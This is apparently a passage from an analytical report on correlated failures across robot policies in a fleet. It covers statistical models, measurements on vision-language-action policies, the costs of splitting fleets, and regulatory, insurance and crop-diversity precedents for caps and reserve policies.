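Two policies can fail on the same input far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 99% of a household robot's pictures are ordinary, and a randomly chosen policy has a 0.1% chance of failing on each. The other 1% show low sun on a glass shelf, and the chance of failure on each of those is 50%. A policy then fails on about 0.6% of all pictures (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5). If two policies failed independently, both would fail on about 36 pictures in a million. Instead, both fail on about 2,500 in a million (0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5²), which is 70 times as many, and nearly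 all of these show sunlit shelves. The correlation r between the two policies' failures is about 0.41.

Voting hardly helps in this example because the majority is wrong half the time at a sunlit shelf. A majority vote of three policies fails on 0.5% of pictures, compared with 0.6% for one policy.

A fleet split between policies does better, since each robot runs one policy and doesn't need a majority of them to be right. If a sunlit shelf would defeat half of all the policies that anyone might train, it has a 1 in 2 chance of defeating every robot in a fleet with one policy, and a 1 in 16 chance in a fleet with four. But if it would defeat 95% of them, it still has an 81% chance of defeating all four.

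In the model, all versions come from the same process. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to versions made in different ways, which may tend to fail on different inputs. Their extension replaces the variance with the covariance between the two sets of failure probabilities, which can be negative. A policy that relies on touch might do best on the inputs where a policy that relies on cameras does worst. These two policies would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

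Independence is hard to confirm for rare, serious failures, where it matters most. If two policies each cause a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, independence implies a joint failure once in 100 million. By the rule of three, a maker would have to run both policies on 300 million tasks without a joint failure to be confident of a rate that low. For similar reasons, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail.

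### Training several policies on the same recordings

A maker can train several different policies on one set of recordings by changing the seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the recordings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows when this prevents shared failures. Its models give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan, so the results apply to robot movements only by analogy.

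Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold define conjunctive error as the event that all k models are wrong about the same input x. Let q be the probability that a single model is wrong about x, over a random training sample and seed. If each of the k models has its own independent sample, all k are wrong with probability qᵏ. They ask how close a maker can get to qᵏ with one sample.

Whether different policies fail on different inputs depends on whether the failure comes from the random seed or the training data. Suppose the recordings include several sunlit shelves, but one training run in ten still learns to mistake the bright line of sunlight for the edge of the shelf. Two runs will both make this mistake one time in 100, and four runs one time in 10,000, so new seeds are nearly as good as new data. If the recordings include no sunlit shelves, almost every run will make the mistake whatever its seed,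 and training four policies will do little to prevent shared failures.

For failures that depend on the seed, Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee. It covers training methods that, when the seed stays the same, usually give the same answer about x even after learning from a different sample. Each seed then has a usual answer. If most seeds' usual answers are right, several new seeds are unlikely to be wrong together. Let ρ be the largest probability that two samples lead to different answers. If q is below one half, all k models are wrong with probability at most

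(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for all but a fraction √ρ of the samples the maker might have drawn. With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, the bound for four models is about 0.015%, and it holds for at least 99% of samples. But the amount of data needed to make training this consistent grows roughly with 1/ρ². Unless a maker needs the consistency for another reason, they consider it more practical to train each model on its own sample.

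There is a proven limit on how much training more models can help with situations missing from the data. In the worst case, pushing the conjunctive error on an input below γ takes at least a constant multiple of log(1/γ) times the data needed to train one accurate model, however many models the maker trains. Suppose one kitchen recording in 10,000 shows a sunlit shelf. A set of 10,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing none, and that chance falls to 1% with 46,000 recordings and 0.01% with 92,000.

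That is fairly modest, but the calculation assumes that the recordings are a random sample of what the robots will meet. If people make the recordings only between ten and four, low sun may never appear in them, and more recordings on the same schedule won't help.

The paper also covers models that share a backbone. Suppose one backbone in ten has a blind spot for sunlit glass, so that 80% of the policies fine-tuned from it fail there, compared with 1% for other backbones. The average failure probability is then 0.089, so two policies with separate backbones both fail with probability 0.089², or about 0.8%. If they share a backbone, the probability is about 6.4% (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.01²). This is the Eckhardt-Lee result with variation between backbones instead of inputs. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot repair a blind spot inherited from the backbone.

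### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have better evidence about shared errors among language models than among robot policies, because they can cheaply ask dozens of language models the same questions.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. By the formula used earlier for the effective number of robots, averaging the three models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters.

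The 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome gives them the same error, even though neither holds a mistaken belief. Spiro contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so they are not directly comparable.

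*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines which differences between models are associated with fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each pair of models, they measured how much the answers differed in meaning, then used a file compressor to compare wording and structure. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this second measure that length and choice of characters could explain, then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

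Pairs of models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once structural difference was held fixed. The practical benefit of choosing models for structural difference was modest. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

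As with crop varieties, obvious differences don't guarantee different weaknesses. Nobody appears to have tried the compression measure on robot movements.

### Measurements on robot policies

No study seems to have set out to measure how often VLAs fail together, but three have published enough figures to work it out.

*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran four VLAs from the same 600 starting points in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the patch experiments. This gives 3,600 pairs of matching runs across the six possible pairs of policies. *PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026) ran three VLAs through the same 380 LIBERO episodes. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs on simulated tables cluttered with irrelevant objects.

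The table compares the number of joint failures in these studies with the number expected if the policies failed independently at their overall rates. The two LIBERO studies use different policies that are both called UniVLA.

| Study | Policies | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ta and Le | π0.5 and UniVLA | 0.9 of 380 | 4 |
| Ta and Le | UniVLA and OpenVLA | 10.1 of 380 | 13 |
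| Ta and Le | π0.5 and OpenVLA | 2.9 of 380 | 3 |
| Lin and colleagues | All six pairs of four policies | 63 of 3,600 | 89 |
| Rasouli and colleagues | π0, CogACT and SpatialVLA, all three failing | about 21% of scenes | about 33% |

In every row, the policies failed together at least slightly more often than independent ones would, but they were much less alike than copies of one policy would be. Two of the policies, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, use no random numbers while operating. When Lin and colleagues repeated a run of either one, the simulated arm followed exactly the same path each time. These two policies have the same backbone, yet OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 45% of the situations where OpenVLA failed, compared with 33% of all situations.

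Some of the excess arises because certain tasks are hard for every policy, as the Eckhardt-Lee model predicts. UniVLA and OpenVLA failed together 13 times instead of the expected 10, but both did worst on the group of long tasks. If their failures were independent within each of the four task groups, they would be expected to fail together 12.7 times. The same adjustment raises the expected number for π0.5 and UniVLA from 0.9 to 1.4, still well below the actual four, but four joint failures are too few to support a firm conclusion.

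Lin and colleagues also corrupted the camera images with noise, shifts, changes in brightness and random squares, which had a much stronger effect. At the heaviest setting, both policies failed in 3,564 of the 3,600 pairs. These joint failures were no more frequent than independence would predict, because each policy failed almost every time. In clean runs, π0.5 failed 0.8% of the time and UniVLA 3.8%. But if a fleet met the heavily corrupted images in only 1% of its runs, and the policies' clean failures were independent, the two would fail together about 12 times as often as independence would predict from their overall failure rates.

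At the next lower setting, π0.5 still succeeded in 57% of runs, OpenVLA-OFT in 32%, UniVLA in 11% and OpenVLA in 7%. Using different policies may therefore help most against triggers of moderate severity, since an input that completely ruins the picture makes them all fail.

*EBench* (2026) compared four policies on 26 tasks, and all four failed every attempt at two of them. On some other tasks, π0 and π0.5 did far better than a policy called XVLA, by 86 percentage points on one involving detergent, while XVLA did better on others.

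*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten general-purpose AI models on 157 simulated tasks, many of them text-based. The best model completed 126. Adding the model that complemented it best brought the total to 137, a third model raised it to 140, and all ten together reached 142. The second model therefore accounted for 11 of the 16 additional tasks. However, these totals count a task as done if any of the models can do it, and a household robot running one policy can't use a skill that only another robot's policy has.

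All these figures come from simulation. The policies in each study differ in several ways at once, and some probably learned from the same recordings. No study trained one policy several times with different seeds or on separate recordings, so these studies can't show which kind of difference made the failures less correlated.

### What a split fleet gives up

A single policy can learn from every robot that runs it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured how much this helps on up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model. The method, called Collective Experience Learning, starts from a policy already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then attempt a task repeatedly while operators reset the scene and record only whether each attempt succeeded. The policy learns to imitate the successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resemble those just before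 a failure.

In the hardest task, a robot packs a phone and its accessories into a box and closes the lid. Training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had not taken part in the training.

The 79.2% is the success rate before the training, so it doesn't show that splitting a fleet would lower the success rate by 19 percentage points. The researchers also trained with fewer robots, each working for the same length of time, and those results are a better guide. The table shows the results with half and a quarter as many robots. For phone packing, it uses 64 robots as the full fleet because the study did not test 48 or 24.

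| Task | Full fleet | Success, full fleet | Half the robots | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 robots | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| Folding T-shirts | 16 robots | 98.3% | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 robots | 97.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 robots | 93.3% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Packing a phone | 64 robots | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.7% |

Halving the fleet lowered performance by at most four percentage points. Using a quarter of the fleet lowered it by between 2.5 and 18 points, and left the policy slightly worse on T-shirts and stools than before the training. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each figure comes from one trained policy and 120 attempts.

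Splitting a fleet would not necessarily cause losses this large. A group with a quarter of the robots could catch up, at least partly, by collecting data for longer, or the groups could share their recordings. If a fleet of a million robots were split into four, each group would still have 250,000, probably more than enough to learn common skills. The loss would be in rare situations, because a trigger that the whole fleet meets ten times a day would appear in each separate dataset only two or three times a day.

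Often the bigger drawback of using several policies is that the others aren't as good as the best one. In the clean runs by Lin and colleagues, π0.5 failed 0.8% of the time, whereas a fleet divided equally among all four policies would have failed 15% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT did worse there than in its published results, but a fleet divided equally among the other three would still have failed 9.5% of the time. At the heaviest corruption, dividing the fleet would have helped almost no robots, because all four policies failed. An operator needs alternatives nearly as good as its best policy, and there may not be many.

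### Ways to make policies differ

The table lists the main ways to make policies differ, probably from cheapest to most expensive.

| What differs | Shared failures it may prevent | Shared failures that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Mistakes that only some training runs make | Gaps in the recordings, flaws in the backbone | Another training run and more testing |
| Backbone | Blind spots that come from one backbone | Gaps in the recordings | More testing, and repairs that may not transfer |
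| Recordings | Gaps in one set of recordings | Situations that nobody recorded | Less experience for each policy |
| Sensors | Conditions that disturb one kind of sensor | Wrong responses to a correct reading | Different hardware, and recordings that are harder to share |
| Supplier | Potentially all of the above | Whatever the suppliers have in common | Separate development, integration and testing |

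With the approaches in the top two rows, the operator can pool its data. Every policy learns from every robot's recordings but has its own seed or backbone. The extra training may be practical, since each run of Collective Experience Learning took seven to eight hours. A policy can imitate another policy's successes if the robots have the same kind of body. But pooling also passes on any mistake that looks like a success, such as the glass left over the edge of a shelf, and it doesn't prepare policies for situations missing from the pool.

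Giving each policy separate recordings could fix that, but only if the recordings cover different conditions. Randomly dividing a set that contains no low sun produces two sets without low sun. Random division can still help in theory. Cohen and colleagues point to a result for problems where some rule the model can represent is always right. Let n be the number of examples in each half and d a measure of how flexible the model is. Two models trained on separate halves are both wrong on the same input at most about d/n of the time. One model trained on all the examples and used twice has a higher worst-case rate, about (d/n) × log(n/d). Each of the two models is likely to be less accurate than the single one, though, so total failures may rise even as joint failures fall.

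Giving two policies different sensors comes closest to the helpful case in the extended Eckhardt-Lee model, in which one policy does well where the other does badly. But many depth cameras use infrared light, which sunlight also contains, so a depth camera might fail at the same sunlit shelf as an ordinary camera, while a force sensor in the wrist wouldn't. Different sensors also don't help if the robot detects a hazard and then responds badly, as in Waymo's flooded-road defect.

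Buying from several suppliers changes the most at once, but the operator may not know what the suppliers have in common. It can ask each one which backbone, public recordings and cloud services it uses. Buying from several suppliers is also expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, though language models have made programs much cheaper to write. That could help with the hand-written parts of a robot, such as its safety monitor, but less with a policy, because recordings and testing make up most of its cost. If the same language model writes every version of the monitor, the versions may also contain the same mistakes.

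Before paying to deploy policies, an operator can run each candidate on the same recorded pictures and simulated tasks and count how often they fail together. The tests need to include low sun, smudged lenses and other likely triggers, because two policies that fail together little more often than chance on ordinary pictures, as most pairs did in LIBERO, may still have the same blind spot.

Two different policies could also run on the same robot, which would stop when their commands disagreed too much. Measurements by Lin and colleagues suggest that the threshold for stopping would be hard to set. When two policies both succeeded, their paths were typically 1.2 centimetres apart by the study's measure, compared with 3.8 centimetres when only one succeeded. But the ranges overlapped, so a gap of about two centimetres could occur in either case. If both policies misjudged the sunlit shelf in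 the same way, their commands would agree, so the robot would not stop and would drop the glass.

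## Whether regulators should require diversity

An operator that puts its best policy on every robot will have the fewest ordinary failures, but if all the robots fail together, that also harms other people. Drivers stuck behind stalled robotaxis have no say in how many policies the fleet runs, which gives regulators a reason to step in. No regulator appears to have required an operator to run different policies on its robots yet, and the argument for a strict requirement is weaker than it first looks.

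### Six possible requirements

A regulator could require diversity in the policy itself, in the services around it, or only in what the operator keeps on standby. The last three rows of the table deal with the same failures, though they are not strictly diversity rules.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of robots running one checkpoint | A flaw in one set of weights | Records of what each robot runs, and tests of how often the policies fail together |
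| At least two suppliers for critical services | An outage or a bad change at one supplier | Switch one supplier off in a drill |
| Reserve policy | A long shutdown after the maker withdraws the main policy | Move a random sample of robots to the reserve without warning |
| Mandatory staged rollout | A new flaw that shows itself early | Release logs, and stop conditions filed in advance |
| Fallback that works without the cloud | Loss of communications or remote help | Cut the connection to many robots at once |
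| Disclosure of shared backbones | A flaw that several makers have without knowing it | Training records, and comparison of the weights |

The cap is the hardest to check. Each robot could report a hash, a short code calculated from the checkpoint file that changes if even one weight changes. Matching hashes show that two robots run the same weights, but different hashes are weak evidence that their policies behave differently, because a maker could change a single weight and call the result a second policy. The rule would need a test of behaviour, such as a limit on how often two policies fail on the same pictures from a set the regulator keeps secret.

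Two suppliers may rent computers in the same data centre. Switching one supplier off wouldn't reveal this, so the regulator would also have to ask what each supplier depends on. A rule requiring staged rollouts is easy to check from logs, but it needs an exception for urgent repairs.

When one maker reports a flaw, disclosure lets the regulator know which other makers to call, though it doesn't prevent failures by itself. Fine-tuned weights usually stay fairly close to those of the backbone, so an inspector with both sets of weights could often tell if a maker had failed to disclose a backbone.

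### Rules and standards in December 2026

US vehicle law mostly addresses defects after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before sending an update to every car. If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. Vehicle recall law doesn't cover household robots.

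UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything that the authorities approved. A car whose update fails must be able to return to the earlier version or reach a safe state. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to release an update to a small group of cars first. The United States does not apply the regulation. China has its own mandatory standard on software updates, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to vehicle types submitted for approval from 1 July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

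The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most robots, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It will require control systems to withstand foreseeable faults and tampering, and an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act created confusing requirements.

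A revised version of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. According to Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, it now treats safety as a property of a particular application, not of the robot alone. A standard for walking robots was still a working draft in July 2026. Reichwein runs a company in this field and so has an interest in strict qualification, but he fairly points out that weights can be moved to a new body in hours while the safety assessment cannot. For the same reason, a second policy would probably need its own assessment in every application, so these standards make a mixed fleet more expensive.

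China has gone furthest toward requiring a fallback. In June 2026, the draft of its mandatory standard for automated driving required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网's July account of the Wuhan stoppage. The government issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Systems that can drive without constant human attention must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and outside organisations will test them, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). That summary mentions rules for when and how a car must stop safely, but not the clause on lost communication. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, so some version of the clause may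 well have survived.

Shanghai regulates how much help must be available when driverless cars stop. Since 30 October 2026, companies testing or demonstrating these cars there have had to send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that they also need one remote safety officer per car, or one per three cars with approval. At the lower ratio, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have 333 officers, far more than the 63 people who could keep up with requests in the earlier power-cut example. But these officers also supervise cars, and employing so many would be expensive for a mature service. The 15-minute rule would also be much harder to meet if a hundred cars stopped at once than if one did.

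None of these rules appears to require different policies across a fleet. They are mostly used to assess whether one type of vehicle or robot is safe, and the result doesn't depend on the number of copies. That could change with amendments to UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving. The EU, China, Japan, the United States and others proposed work on amendments in November 2026, with final drafts due by January 2029.

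### Arguments for and against a cap

A cap can protect against flaws that nobody has found. If no checkpoint may run on more than half of the robots, a hidden trigger in one checkpoint can't affect more than half of the robots, as long as the others don't have the same flaw. The cap helps even if whoever planted a backdoor waits until after the rollout to trigger it.

A second policy also lets some service continue when the maker or a regulator withdraws the first. China's draft road traffic law would let authorities suspend an automated driving system that they consider risky, and a suspension would stop every vehicle that uses the system. For someone who depends on a robot to get out of bed, a month without it is a serious harm. A regulator that can only stop every robot or none may wait too long to do so. But a second policy does not help if the authorities restrict the whole industry,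 as China did when it stopped issuing licences after the Wuhan incident.

There are considerable practical objections to requiring diversity. Waymo repaired the school-bus flaw by updating every affected car. Under a strict cap, it would have had to leave the flaw in half of them or develop two repairs. A maker could also comply easily by keeping half of its fleet on last year's checkpoint, which would be worse in known ways and might have the same hidden flaws. A market-wide cap would protect makers of worse policies from competition. A start-up with 200 robots can hardly develop two policies, so the rule would need a minimum fleet size.

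### The cost of using the second-best policy

Even a cap with sensible exceptions puts some robots on a worse policy. Suppose a million robots all run the best policy, which causes one injury per million robot-days. That is one injury a day. If the second-best policy causes two per million robot-days and half of the robots switch to it, the total becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 injuries a day

or about 183 more injuries a year. Those would happen year after year, while the disaster that the cap guards against may never come.

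To compare the two, suppose each policy also has a 1% chance per year of a mass failure, in which one in every 100 robots running it injures someone on the same day.

| Arrangement | Ordinary injuries a year | Mass failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy on every robot | 365 | 1% chance a year of 10,000 injuries |
| Half on each policy, no shared flaws | 548 | 2% chance a year of 5,000 injuries |
| Half on each policy, all serious flaws shared | 548 | 1% chance a year of 10,000 injuries |
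| 95% on the best, 5% on the second best | 383 | 1% chance of 9,500 and 1% chance of 500 |

As in the earlier example of four policies, splitting the fleet doesn't change the average number of injuries from mass failures, which is 100 a year in every row. So if every injury counts equally, the cap adds 183 injuries a year and prevents none, however likely a mass failure is. It could prevent some if the second policy were worse on ordinary days but less prone to mass failures.

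A smaller worst case can justify the cap when harm grows faster than the number of injuries. Suppose hospitals can treat 2,000 of these injuries in a day. Beyond that, delays make every injury worse, so that X injuries do as much harm as X²/2,000 ordinary ones. A mass failure with 10,000 injuries then counts as 50,000, and one with 5,000 counts as 12,500. The cap therefore cuts the average yearly harm from mass failures from 500 (1% of 50,000) to 250 (2% of 12,500). This reduction of 250 exceeds the 183 additional ordinary injuries, so the cap is narrowly worthwhile. It would not be if the chance of a mass failure were below about 0.7% a year, or if the second-best policy caused more than about 2.4 injuries per million robot-days.

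Household robots spread across a continent would probably not overload hospitals like this, since 10,000 injuries might mean two or three at each. Robotaxis in one city, or delivery robots in one hospital, could much more easily overwhelm the people who have to deal with their failures. If a cap makes sense anywhere, it makes sense for robots that share roads, crews or corridors, and a regulator could apply it city by city.

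The example also assumes that we know which policy is better. After a million robot-days on each, there is about a 40% chance that the worse policy has caused no more injuries than the better one. After ten million on each, which takes 20 days with half a million robots per policy, the chance is about 4%. A split is therefore easy to defend while nobody can tell which policy is better, and it is a good way to find out. Once that is clear, continuing the split means accepting the worse policy's additional injuries.

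A reserve policy provides much of the continuity that a cap does, with fewer injuries. The second-best policy injures nobody while it is kept ready but unused. Running on all million robots, it causes one more injury a day than the best policy, so it would have to run for half the year to cause as many additional injuries as the cap. The maker could run it permanently on 5% of the robots to show that it still works, which would cause about 18 additional injuries a year. However, a reserve can't make the first mass failure much smaller.

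### Two policies with one backbone

The third row of the table shows what can happen when both policies share a backbone. The operator complies with the cap, because each checkpoint runs on half of the robots. But if the serious flaws are all in the backbone, a mass failure still injures 10,000 people, and there are 183 additional injuries a year with no safety benefit in return.

Partial sharing is more likely. If a fraction β of the mass-failure risk comes from something the two policies have in common, the saving in the hospital example shrinks from 250 to

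250 × (1 − β)

This no longer offsets the 183 additional injuries once β exceeds about 0.27. The simulated tests showed that separate policies share some errors, but nobody has measured β for rare, serious failures. A regulator that imposed a 50% cap now wouldn't know whether it was reducing harm or increasing it.

A better rule would limit the chance that a serious flaw in one robot is also present in another robot picked at random. If all robots run the same policy, that chance is 100%. If half the robots run one policy and half run an unrelated one, it is about 50%, and if the two policies share 80% of their serious flaws, it is about 90% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). This rule would be harder to evade than a limit on checkpoints, but it could only cover flaws that the regulator knows how to test for.

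### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for a large number of claims from one cause. They have long managed it by insuring customers in different places, so that one storm can't hit them all. Swiss Re Institute's *sigma No 3/2026* (2026), which is about data centres, states that accumulation now follows networks as well as geography. The same should apply to robots, so an insurer with customers in 40 countries has not spread this risk if all their robots run the same checkpoint.

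Munich Re, which has insured AI products since 2018, describes AI as systematic, meaning that it repeats the same mistakes until somebody finds and corrects them. This report calls that repeated failure. Munich Re's *AI Whitepaper* describes a research project on how correlated errors create accumulation risk when several AI models operate together. Berger, Munich Re's AI insurance specialist, told Insurance Business' *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* that if one model makes a certain error, others built on the same foundation could make it too. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, also warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries at once, and that existing methods model such losses poorly.

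None of this is specifically about robot fleets. Berger's example in Reinsurance News is copyright infringement, where a risk in the foundation model passes to the applications built on it. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) presents accumulation as something for insurers to understand, price and manage.

Insurance pricing could encourage mixed fleets without any law, but the public would not always benefit. Suppose each injury in the earlier example costs the insurer $100,000. If the whole fleet runs one learned policy, the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion after a mass failure. If the fleet is split between two unrelated policies, it needs $500 million, unless both fail in the same year. If holding that money costs 5% a year, the split saves the insurer $25 million, while the 183 additional injuries cost it only about $18 million. The insurer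 could then offer the operator a discount for an arrangement that injures more people, so a regulator should not take such a discount as evidence that mixing policies makes a fleet safer.

### What followed the 1972 warning about crops

The US government faced a similar choice after the National Academy of Sciences' 1972 report on crop uniformity. *The Department Of Agriculture Can Minimize The Risk Of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists the Academy's recommendations: watching for foreign pests, creating a committee to monitor crops, enlarging seed collections, researching resistance and finding some way to soften the economic losses. None of these limited how much of one variety farmers could plant.

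A regulator that doesn't know how many robots run each checkpoint could not enforce a cap. The Department of Agriculture lacked comparable data on crops. When GAO asked for an updated version of the Academy's table of how much land the leading varieties occupied, the department couldn't produce one. By 1993 it had stopped monitoring those shares, according to the National Research Council. The department's coordinating bodies also lacked authority. It set up a national system to coordinate its seed collections in 1974 and an advisory board in 1975, but neither could give orders to the people who ran the collections. In 1976, the national seed laboratory received a funding increase that included $100,000 for growing fresh seed, and spent most of the increase on staff. The coordinating committee had no power to prevent this.

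Crops became more varied by some measures. The six leading inbred lines of corn accounted for 71% of corn land in 1969 and 43% in 1980. But a comparison of 138 commercial hybrids from 1986 with those of 1981 found no further change in genetic diversity. The number of wheat varieties rose from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984, yet 400 winter wheats all descended from 74 ancestors. The National Research Council warned that companies may sell very similar varieties under different names. A robot maker might respond to a cap on checkpoints in the same way, by releasing very similar checkpoints under different names.

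In a 1981 survey, 64% of corn breeders thought that genetic vulnerability was not a serious problem in their crop, and 5% thought that it was. They expected to replace a failing variety before farmers suffered badly. American corn has had no repeat of the 1970 blight, so they may have been right that fast replacement can provide much of the protection that diversity does. That supports a reserve policy more than a cap.

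Reserves need checking, though. The National Research Council reports that, in tests between 1979 and 1989, the share of seeds that would still sprout was either unknown or below 65% for 29% of the samples in the national seed laboratory. The council's 1991 report, *The U.S. National Plant Germplasm System*, concluded that the system could hardly function properly without a major overhaul. Old checkpoints also need regular drills because, although they don't decay as seed does, an untested one may not work when it is needed.

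Dry beans provide the clearest test of whether monitoring is enough. After the 1972 report, Adams, who co-wrote it, scored how alike the bean varieties were on 36 traits. He combined the scores with the area planted to each variety to produce an index for each state, similar to the measure suggested above for robots. In 1977 the index showed a risk to pinto beans that was greatest in Colorado and Wyoming. Rust, a fungal disease, destroyed 25 to 50% of the crop in that region in 1981 and 1982.

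Most pinto growers kept planting susceptible varieties until the epidemic. Even after a lighter epidemic in 1987, those varieties occupied 40% of the pinto land in parts of the region. The prediction was right, but no one was required to act on it. A disclosure rule for robot backbones could fail in the same way unless it also specifies what a maker must do when too many robots depend on the same backbone, such as slowing its rollouts or proving that its reserve works.
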